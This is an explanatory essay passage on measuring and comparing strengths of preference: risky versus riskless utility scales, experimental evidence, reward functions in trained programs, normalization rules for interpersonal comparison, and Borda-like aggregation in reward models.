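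Defenders of expected utility disagreed in their replies. Savage denied that the riskless scale existed or could be measured. Luce and Raiffa accepted that it might exist but saw no reason for the two scales to match. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg had already warned against confusing them, and Abdellaoui and colleagues list him among those who stressed the difference between attitudes to risk and the value of an extra amount without risk.

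Bouyssou and Vansnick identify the condition that makes the scales match. Whenever an outcome is as good as an even gamble on a better and a worse one, it must also lie halfway between them in strength of preference. The neutral agent satisfies this condition, since an even gamble on L and N is as good to it as an outcome worth 5, halfway between 0 and 10. The cautious agent violates it, since the gamble's expected square root is 5, which makes the gamble as good as an outcome worth 25, although the halfway point is 50. The condition doesn't follow from the existence of the two scales, so Bouyssou and Vansnick reject a theorem in which Allais claimed that the scales always match.

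Their proof also requires every lottery to have an outcome that is exactly as good. This is reasonable when the outcomes are amounts of money, but not when there are only three outcomes. With few outcomes, two scales can put all differences in the same order and still give different ratios between them. In one of their examples, the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for lotteries and values of 0, 1 and 4 for preference differences. The upper step is larger on both scales, but it is twice the lower step on the first and three times the lower step on the second.

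Sarin reached a related result in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982). His key assumption is that the size of an improvement in one state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent would get in the others. Suppose a coin flip determines the outcome, and we replace M with L on heads. The neutral agent's expected value rises by 2 whether tails gives N (from 3 to 5) or L (from 8 to 10).

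To apply the assumption to the cautious agent, we can score each lottery by the value of an equally good outcome. If tails gives N, the improvement raises the score from 9 to 25, a gain of 16. If tails gives L, it raises the score from 64 to 100, a gain of 36. The agent therefore violates Sarin's assumption.

Whether the agent should satisfy the assumption is debatable. A cautious person may well care about the combination of outcomes, as insurance is valuable because it pays when other things go badly. Bouyssou and Vansnick consider someone who accepts the axioms of expected utility but whose two scales still differ. This person could explain the difference by the pleasure or displeasure of taking risks, or by possible regret and disappointment. A defender of Harsanyi could answer that disappointment is part of the outcome, so losing a gamble and ending in N is worse than simply being given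 N. But if we describe outcomes in this much detail, we can no longer assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up, and we used that assumption to infer its preference between winning and losing from its choice of policies.

### Evidence from people

Experimenters have measured both scales in the same people, using gambles for one and judgments about the size of improvements for the other. In most of the early experiments that Bouyssou and Vansnick review, the two differed considerably. When asked to explain the difference, people mentioned features of the risky situation. But the evidence was weak, because in one experiment the results of two different gamble procedures differed from each other about as much as the gamble results differed from the judgments.

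*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997) reports a larger study of 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices. The researchers measured both scales in two consecutive years and rejected a linear relation between them in favor of an exponential one.

If the relation is exponential, a person's caution doesn't depend on how well off they already are. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that the relation must be linear or exponential if adding the same amount of value to every outcome of a gamble raises the value of its certain equivalent by that amount. Under this condition, someone who finds an even gamble on values of 0 and 10 as good as a certain 4 would find an even gamble on 20 and 30 as good as a certain 24.

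Most of the farmers, however, were more willing to take risks than their judgments of strength would predict, so their gambles exaggerated the upper steps on the scale. Farmers also differed widely from one another. The study found no significant overall change between the two years, but the correlation between an individual's results in each year was low. Using one year's results to convert a farmer's gambles into strengths would therefore risk getting the next year's strengths wrong.

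The difference between the scales may also come from the theory used to analyze the gambles. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that the classic studies assumed expected utility. If people distort probabilities, an analysis based on this assumption includes the distortion in their estimated utilities. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, instead replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). On average, people give a probability of 1/3 a weight of about 1/3, but a probability of 2/3 a weight of only about 0.51.

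To measure utility without knowing these weights, the researchers first looked for an amount t₁ that made two gambles equally good. One gave a 1/3 chance of t₁ and otherwise 1,000 French francs. The other gave a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. If w is the weight of 1/3, indifference implies

w · [U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1 − w) · [U(2,000) − U(1,000)].

They then replaced the 5,000 francs with t₁ and looked for a larger amount t₂ that restored indifference, and so on up to t₆. The right side of the equation never changes, so every step from one amount to the next adds the same utility, whatever w is.

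For the comparison with introspection, they asked the same people for an amount s₂ such that the improvement from t₁ to s₂ was as strong as the improvement from 5,000 francs to t₁. They continued in the same way up to s₆. This procedure involved no choices and no risk.

Among the 47 economics students whose answers were used, the amounts from the two methods did not differ significantly at any step. In a third method, 34 of the students stated what certain amount was as good as a gamble with a 1/3 chance of the better prize, and the resulting utilities were similar. When the chance was 2/3, the utilities clearly differed under expected utility, but using the weight of 0.51 removed the discrepancy.

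This correction matters for any ratio based on indifference probabilities. Suppose a person is indifferent between M and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of L and a 1/3 chance of N. Under expected utility, M is two thirds of the way from N to L, so the step from M to L is half the step from N to M. If the 2/3 chance instead gets a weight of 0.51, M is almost exactly in the middle, and the ratio of the two steps rises from 0.5 to 0.96.

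The experiment suggests that people's choices carry information about the strengths they report, contrary to the ordinalist claim that choices reveal only an order. But it is far from conclusive. Finding no significant differences among 47 students doesn't prove that the scales are the same, and the average final amount was about 30,000 francs from introspection but less than 27,000 from the gambles. The stakes were hypothetical, and the researchers applied one average weighting function to everybody. They also mention another method, which they considered less reliable, where prospect theory made the disagreement worse.

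The two methods may also agree because they require similar judgments. In the gambles, each increase from one amount to the next has to make up for the same disadvantage of getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether the increase feels large enough, which is close to what people are asked directly in the introspective questions.

### The reward stored in a program

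With people, we have to infer both how they value outcomes and the rule that turns those values into choices. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the rule. Skalse and Abate note that most work in the field assumes the agent is neutral toward risk, although people often aren't. They also describe work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning the values and the rule together from the same behavior. If the learner prefers the simplest overall combination, some degenerate solutions always remain.

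Reading the reward function stored in a program doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose one program stores a reward of 0 for going left and 20 for leaving L, and another stores a shaped version, with 6 for going left and 0 for leaving L. After enough training, both always go left. The engineers can then delete the reward functions, since a trained policy doesn't need one to act, and the two remaining policies can be identical. Yet someone who read the stored numbers as strengths would have concluded that one program had a strong preference for leaving L and the other had none.

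On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, the reward numbers a program learns from might be the strengths of its desires. Two programs that end up with the same policy could then have desires of different strengths, even though every invariant would be the same for both. This would support the skeptic's view that the invariants only describe choices.

Stored rewards can also settle questions that the policy ordering leaves open, such as whether winning the gamble is better than losing it. If the program keeps learning, the answer affects what it will do when the odds change. The code then gives more information about the program's choices in other environments, but not necessarily about anything beyond choice.

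Attitudes to risk are hard to read from code. A program that stores 100, 36 and 0 for L, M and N, takes their square roots and then averages them looks like the cautious agent. But an engineer could move the square root into the function that computes rewards. The program would perform the same calculations in the same order, and its reward function would now return 10, 6 and 0, like the neutral agent's. The only change is where the code separates "reward" from "decision rule", and the engineer may have chosen that point for convenience.

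The larger numbers would be more than an intermediate step if the program also used them elsewhere. For example, it might divide its computing time among goals in proportion to the gains of 64 and 36, or, when it could collect two outcomes, add their values before taking the square root. Either use would be evidence that the step from M to L is the larger one for the program, independent of how it ranks lotteries over single outcomes.

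## Comparing strength between agents, and the missing zero point

Every measure so far describes one agent at a time. Normalized regret shows what fraction of its available range an agent loses by going right, but not whether that agent cares more about going left than another agent cares about going right. That comparison needs a unit that both agents share. We also have no zero point that separates satisfied desires from frustrated ones, so we can't tell whether an agent is getting what it wants or only avoiding something worse.

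Behavior fixes neither the unit nor the zero, since scaling changes the one and shaping changes the other.

Pruss (2025) explains in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism* why this is a problem for desire-satisfaction utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's desires. Suppose two people both prefer a brownie to ice cream, and there is one of each. On this view, the brownie should go to whoever prefers it more strongly. But if we offer them gambles on the two desserts, both will always take the gamble with the higher chance of a brownie, whether they prefer brownies by a little or a lot.

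The view also implies that creating someone is good if their overall satisfaction is positive and bad if it is negative. In the running example, left, right and the gamble are worth 10, 6 and 5, so creating the agent seems to increase the total whichever option it takes. Shaping with Φ(start) = 12 changes these values to −2, −6 and −7, so creating the same agent now seems to reduce the total.

When the number of agents is fixed, the choice of zero doesn't affect how options rank by total value, since lowering one agent's values by 12 lowers every total by 12. It does matter for views that give priority to whoever is worst off, because identifying that agent requires comparing how well off each one is. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) calls these comparisons of level, and distinguishes them from comparisons of how much each person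 gains or loses.

### Where a zero could come from

The convention that terminal states have a value of 0 doesn't provide the missing zero point, because shaping can still change the start state's value from positive to negative. We could let the agent quit immediately and see whether it prefers to continue, but we would need a separate reason to treat quitting as neutral.

Another candidate for the zero point is a prospect that makes no difference to the agent, such as a distant coin landing heads. *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction* (Rossi, 2011) treats this neutral prospect as the natural zero for the intensity of preferences, and the bottom of the agent's ranking as the natural zero for their satisfaction. The two zeros coincide only if the agent is indifferent to everything. If the agent prefers some prospect x to the neutral one, it also prefers the neutral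 one to x being false, so the neutral prospect is not at the bottom.

Neither choice of zero fully meets Pruss's needs. If zero is the bottom of the ranking, nobody's satisfaction can be negative, however miserable their options. If zero is the neutral prospect, it separates good news from bad news, so its position depends on what the agent expects. A return of 6 is bad news to an agent that expected 10 and good news to one that expected 0.

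Feelings may provide a better zero. *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen, 2024) distinguishes behavioral desire, which is only a motivation to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which also involves a positive emotion or a disposition to have one. Mogensen thinks satisfying a desire makes someone better off only if the desire is attitudinal. A person who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what they most want in the behavioral sense, but gives up something good for them. Aversion involves a negative emotion, so the natural zero is where emotions change from positive to negative. Mogensen leaves open what makes an emotion positive.

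A reward function inferred from behavior can at best identify behavioral desires. To know whether an agent has any welfare to add to the total, we would also need to know whether it has emotions. Mogensen argues that the emotions might not have to be conscious. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they did change how much of a drink thirsty people poured and consumed. Critics reply that the faces may have caused conscious feelings too slight or brief for people to report.

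Mogensen also discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's story of a scientist who captures a robot child to cut it open, while its mother pleads for its life. The robots are not conscious, but Kagan thinks that killing the child would be wrong because such robots are agents with preferences. Mogensen thinks that our reaction depends on the robots' emotions, since companies also act on preferences and we don't feel the same way about breaking them up. He gives the story limited weight because it is hard to imagine desperate pleading without imagining conscious feelings.

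Many theories of emotion require an agent to monitor the state of its own body. This would exclude disembodied language models, though Mogensen suspects the requirement may apply only to biological minds.

An agent without emotions could still matter morally. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Mogensen describes Artemis, who reflects rationally, makes sound value judgments and acts on them, but may feel nothing. He argues that she might have no welfare but would still have a claim to direct her own life. Respecting that claim doesn't involve adding her satisfaction to anyone else's, so it requires neither a zero point nor a common unit.

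### Giving every agent the same spread

The simplest way to create a common unit is to stipulate one. The zero-one rule gives each agent's worst option a value of 0 and its best option a value of 1. Normalized regret uses the reverse scale for a single agent's policies, with 0 for the best and 1 for the worst. John Isbell proposed a rule like the zero-one rule in 1959, and relative utilitarianism adds up the resulting values. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) argues that no other rule can compare people if utilities represent the strength of their preferences. He makes this argument against the theory that well-being consists in satisfying preferences.

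In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject Hausman's claim that only one rule is possible. Instead of equalizing the range of each agent's values, we could equalize the standard deviation or one of many other measures of spread.

Suppose two agents face the running example with a fourth option, a sure move to N. The original agent values left, right, the gamble and the sure move at 10, 6, 5 and 0. The other agent, the gambler, enjoys gambling for its own sake and values them at 2.9, 7.1, 10 and 0. The original agent prefers left to right by 4 of its units, and the gambler prefers right to left by 4.2 of its own. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters by dividing each gap by several measures of spread. The last row uses a rule that counts places in each agent's ranking, which Greaves and Lederman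 mention as an example.

| What we equalize | Original agent's gap | Gambler's gap | Who cares more |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Range | 0.40 | 0.42 | Gambler |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 1.10 | Original agent |
| Average distance from the median | 1.45 | 1.18 | Original agent |
| Average gap between two options | 0.77 | 0.74 | Original agent |
| Best minus average | 0.842 | 0.840 | Original agent |
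| Average minus worst | 0.76 | 0.84 | Gambler |
| One place in the ranking | 1 | 1 | Neither |

If the agents have to choose between left and right together, the zero-one rule selects right and the standard deviation rule selects left. All these numbers stay the same when we scale or shift either agent's values, so we can't use invariance to choose between the rules.

### Reasons for choosing one rule

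Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a rule that gives everyone an equal say. They mainly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, but they intend their arguments to apply to people too.

Two of the rules fail a simple symmetry test. An agent with exactly the opposite tastes to the original agent would value the options at −10, −6, −5 and 0. It cares just as much about left versus right, but dividing by the best option minus the average gives a gap of 0.76 instead of 0.84. Dividing by the average minus the worst has the same flaw.

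The range passes this test, but it gives too much influence to agents that sort almost everything into two categories. In one of the paper's examples, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% sure of a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the two theories have equal ranges, any lie is as bad on the second theory as that outcome is on the first, so Sophie should refuse to lie to a murderer who is looking for her family.

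Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two general arguments for equalizing the standard deviation or, equivalently, the variance. One starts from an agent that gives every option the same value and therefore has no influence. An agent's influence is the distance from its list of values to the nearest list whose values are all equal. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation if we use ordinary straight-line distance, proportional to the average distance from the median if we add up the absolute differences, and equal to half the range if we take only the largest difference. STARC leaves the same choice of norm open for a single agent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues lean toward straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but concede that it isn't obviously right.

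The other argument uses the idea of voting power. If we equalize the chance that giving an agent slightly more weight changes the decision, the measure of strength is the average gap between two options. If we also count how much better the new decision is for that agent, the measure is the variance. The paper describes this second version as more natural and tentatively concludes that variance is the best choice.

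However, the variance depends on how we count the options. Suppose there are two identical ways of moving to N instead of one. The ranges don't change, but the standard deviations do. The gaps become 1.05 for the original agent and 1.06 for the gambler, so now the gambler cares more. The paper proposes weighting options by the decision-maker's prior probabilities, which solves this problem if the two moves share the weight of the original one. But people have different priors, so we have to pick one set of probabilities for everybody.

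We also have to decide which options to include. If only left and right counted, each agent's gap would be its whole range, and the disagreement would be a tie. With two options, the zero-one rule is the same as majority voting, which can produce cycles. If three agents rank three options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, a majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule that normalizes within each decision can produce such cycles. They therefore normalize over all the decisions an agent might face, and accept that we will rarely know enough to do so.

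### Equal influence or equal strength?

The rules that equalize the spread treat every agent as caring equally in total. They give the same spread to a person who is passionate about everything and a person who is almost indifferent, so they can't be used to tell whether one person cares more overall.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that normalization can aim to describe how strengths actually compare, or to make decisions fairly when strengths differ or when there is no fact about how they compare. Without normalization, a person with enormously strong preferences could decide everything, and we may think it fair to limit that person's influence.

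Fairness is a good reason to normalize when people make decisions together, but a weaker one when the disagreement is between moral theories, because nobody can be unfair to a theory. Anyone who defends normalization as fair also gives up the claim that normalized values measure strength. Giving everyone one vote, for example, can be fair even though some voters care far more than others.

Normalization also rewards exaggeration. If the original agent claims that right is as bad as N, its gap under the zero-one rule rises from 0.40 to 1, and the joint decision changes from right to left. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, notes that unless a normalization of this general kind lets one party decide everything, it is vulnerable to lying and violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between two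 options shouldn't depend on what else is available.

### What averaged choices hide

When language model developers fit one reward function to many people's choices between replies, they usually combine those people's preferences without normalizing them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice, including how developers can lose welfare by optimizing a model on limited information about preferences.

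One theorem shows that fitting the Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards produces a reward that ranks replies by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. It favors replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some people strongly support.

Suppose 51 people rank three replies X, Y, Z, and 49 people rank them Y, Z, X. If nobody makes mistakes, X wins 51% of its comparisons with the other two replies, Y wins 74.5% and Z wins 24.5%, so Y gets the highest reward. These data fit both of the following populations, whose values we assume are in a shared unit:

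| Population | The 51 value X, Y, Z at | The 49 value X, Y, Z at | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 510 | 949 |
| B | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 510 | 149 |

Choosing Y raises total welfare by 439 in population A and lowers it by 361 in population B, but the comparisons are identical. The zero-one rule wouldn't help, because in population B it would multiply the values of the 49 by five, raise Y's total to 541 and choose Y again. X is the better choice there because the 49 care less, and the rule would remove that difference.

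### Looking beyond preferences

Desires might provide a common unit if preferences can't. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that comparing people is a conceptual problem for theories based on satisfying preferences, but not for theories based on satisfying desires. As Greaves and Lederman explain, a preference relates a person to two things, while a desire relates a person to only one. The strength of a desire therefore might not depend on the person's other options. Barrett thinks we can objectively compare at least some desires, and is optimistic about extending this to more of them.

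A theory of this kind still has to combine a person's desires into a single level of well-being. Counting the satisfied ones isn't enough, because a good job should count for more than a new bicycle. Barrett (2022), in *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, discusses Van der Deijl and Brouwer's objection that no such theory gives a plausible answer when people gain or lose desires. Suppose someone has one satisfied desire and one frustrated desire, and then loses the frustrated one. The number of satisfied desires stays the same, but the share that are satisfied rises from half to all, and it isn't obvious whether the person's life has improved.

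We could also get a unit by assuming that two people want a particular thing equally. An answer to the forum question *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?* suggests that this is plausible for basic needs, such as water after a day without any, because people have similar brains. If Alice and Bob want x equally, and Alice wants y twice as much as x while Bob wants y four times as much as x, then Bob wants y twice as much as Alice does.

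The result depends heavily on this assumption. If we assume that the original agent and the gambler prefer the gamble to N equally strongly, we halve the gambler's values, and its gap is 2.1, compared with 4 for the original agent. If we instead assume that they prefer left to N equally strongly, we multiply the gambler's values by about 3.4, and its gap is 14.5. Shared biology may justify one such assumption for two people, but it doesn't help us choose one for agents that work very differently.

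### Using feelings to compare desires

Williams, in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, describes two people who make the same choices because the differences in value between their options are the same. Bob hates almost everything and picks the least bad option, while Bob* loves almost everything and picks the best. Williams thinks Bob* nevertheless wants to go running more than Bob does. The zero-one rule can't capture this, because it sets each man's best option to 1 and his worst to 0.

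Williams tries to capture it by adding feelings to the evidence. He assumes that everyone's feelings lie on the same scale, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. He also proposes that a rational person desires something for its own sake to the same degree that believing it true gives them pleasure. The correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes the most rational sense of their choices and feelings together. An interpretation that gave Bob* the same low desires as Bob would fit his choices but conflict with his pleasure. Feelings can therefore supply both a zero and a unit.

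The norm requires feelings and desires to match without specifying which should change. Someone who wants honest criticism but feels hurt by it should try to feel less hurt rather than want the criticism less. Feelings can therefore be a poor guide to desires. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but has a stronger emotional reaction to someone cutting in front of her in line. He concludes that her feelings are partly irrational.

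His method can handle a few such cases, because the person's choices show which desire is stronger. It is a bigger problem if all of one person's feelings are out of proportion by the same factor, because nothing in that person's choices would reveal the error. The method also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone's feelings share a scale, and someone who doubts that we can compare desires may well doubt that we can compare pleasures.

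### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi tried to compare the strength of different people's preferences using extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between being Makena and eating meat, and being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. If extended preferences cover lotteries over such lives, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a single scale for both people.

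Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense, but they expect people to disagree about which lives are better, even if everyone is rational and fully informed. They argue that every way of dealing with this has a serious cost:

- We can accept a combined ranking that sometimes contradicts people's preferences about their own lives.
- We can count one life as better than another only if nobody disagrees. Then most lives become impossible to compare. One person who considers education harmful is enough to prevent us from saying that a life with more education is better than an otherwise identical life with less.
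- We can define rationality so that rational people never disagree. Then what it is rational for one person to prefer depends on everyone else's preferences, and the definition becomes circular, because rational preferences were supposed to explain which lives are better.

In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017), Greaves and Lederman describe another obstacle, related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which normalization also violates. Gandjour, in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, finds that several newer models, like Harsanyi's, fail to make the strengths of different people's preferences comparable.

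### Is there a further fact to find?

These proposals all assume that the strength of preferences can be compared between agents. On a relational view, the strength of a preference is only its size relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all the gambler's values by a thousand then describes the same agent in different units, and there is no answer to whether it cares more than the original agent. This would explain why reasonable rules give different answers about the two agents.

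The case of Bob and Bob* doesn't refute this view. A relational theorist can accept that Bob* enjoys running more than Bob does but deny that he wants it more. Williams assumes that Bob* does want it more, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees.

Greaves and Lederman object that some comparisons between people are obviously true. When someone gives $5 to provide a child with a mosquito net, the donor loses far less well-being than the child can expect to gain. They think denying all such facts is implausible and would make sensible public policy impossible. The relational theorist can answer that the comparison is about health or suffering, not about how strongly the donor and the child prefer things. Greaves and Lederman themselves note that other theories of well-being can compare people by their brain states or circumstances.

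It is also unclear how much collective decisions depend on these comparisons. Baccelli (2023), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, concludes that the claim that social choice requires welfare comparisons is false when read narrowly, but that current research supports a broader version.

Those who reject the relational view could treat strength as a basic fact about each agent, an option Greaves and Lederman consider promising and largely unexplored. But such facts would be hard to discover. Trades under certainty could in principle show that the neutral and cautious agents we compared earlier valued outcomes differently, but no trade can show that all of one agent's preferences are a thousand times stronger than another's. The agent with the stronger preferences might make fewer mistakes, but being better at carrying out its choices would have the same effect.
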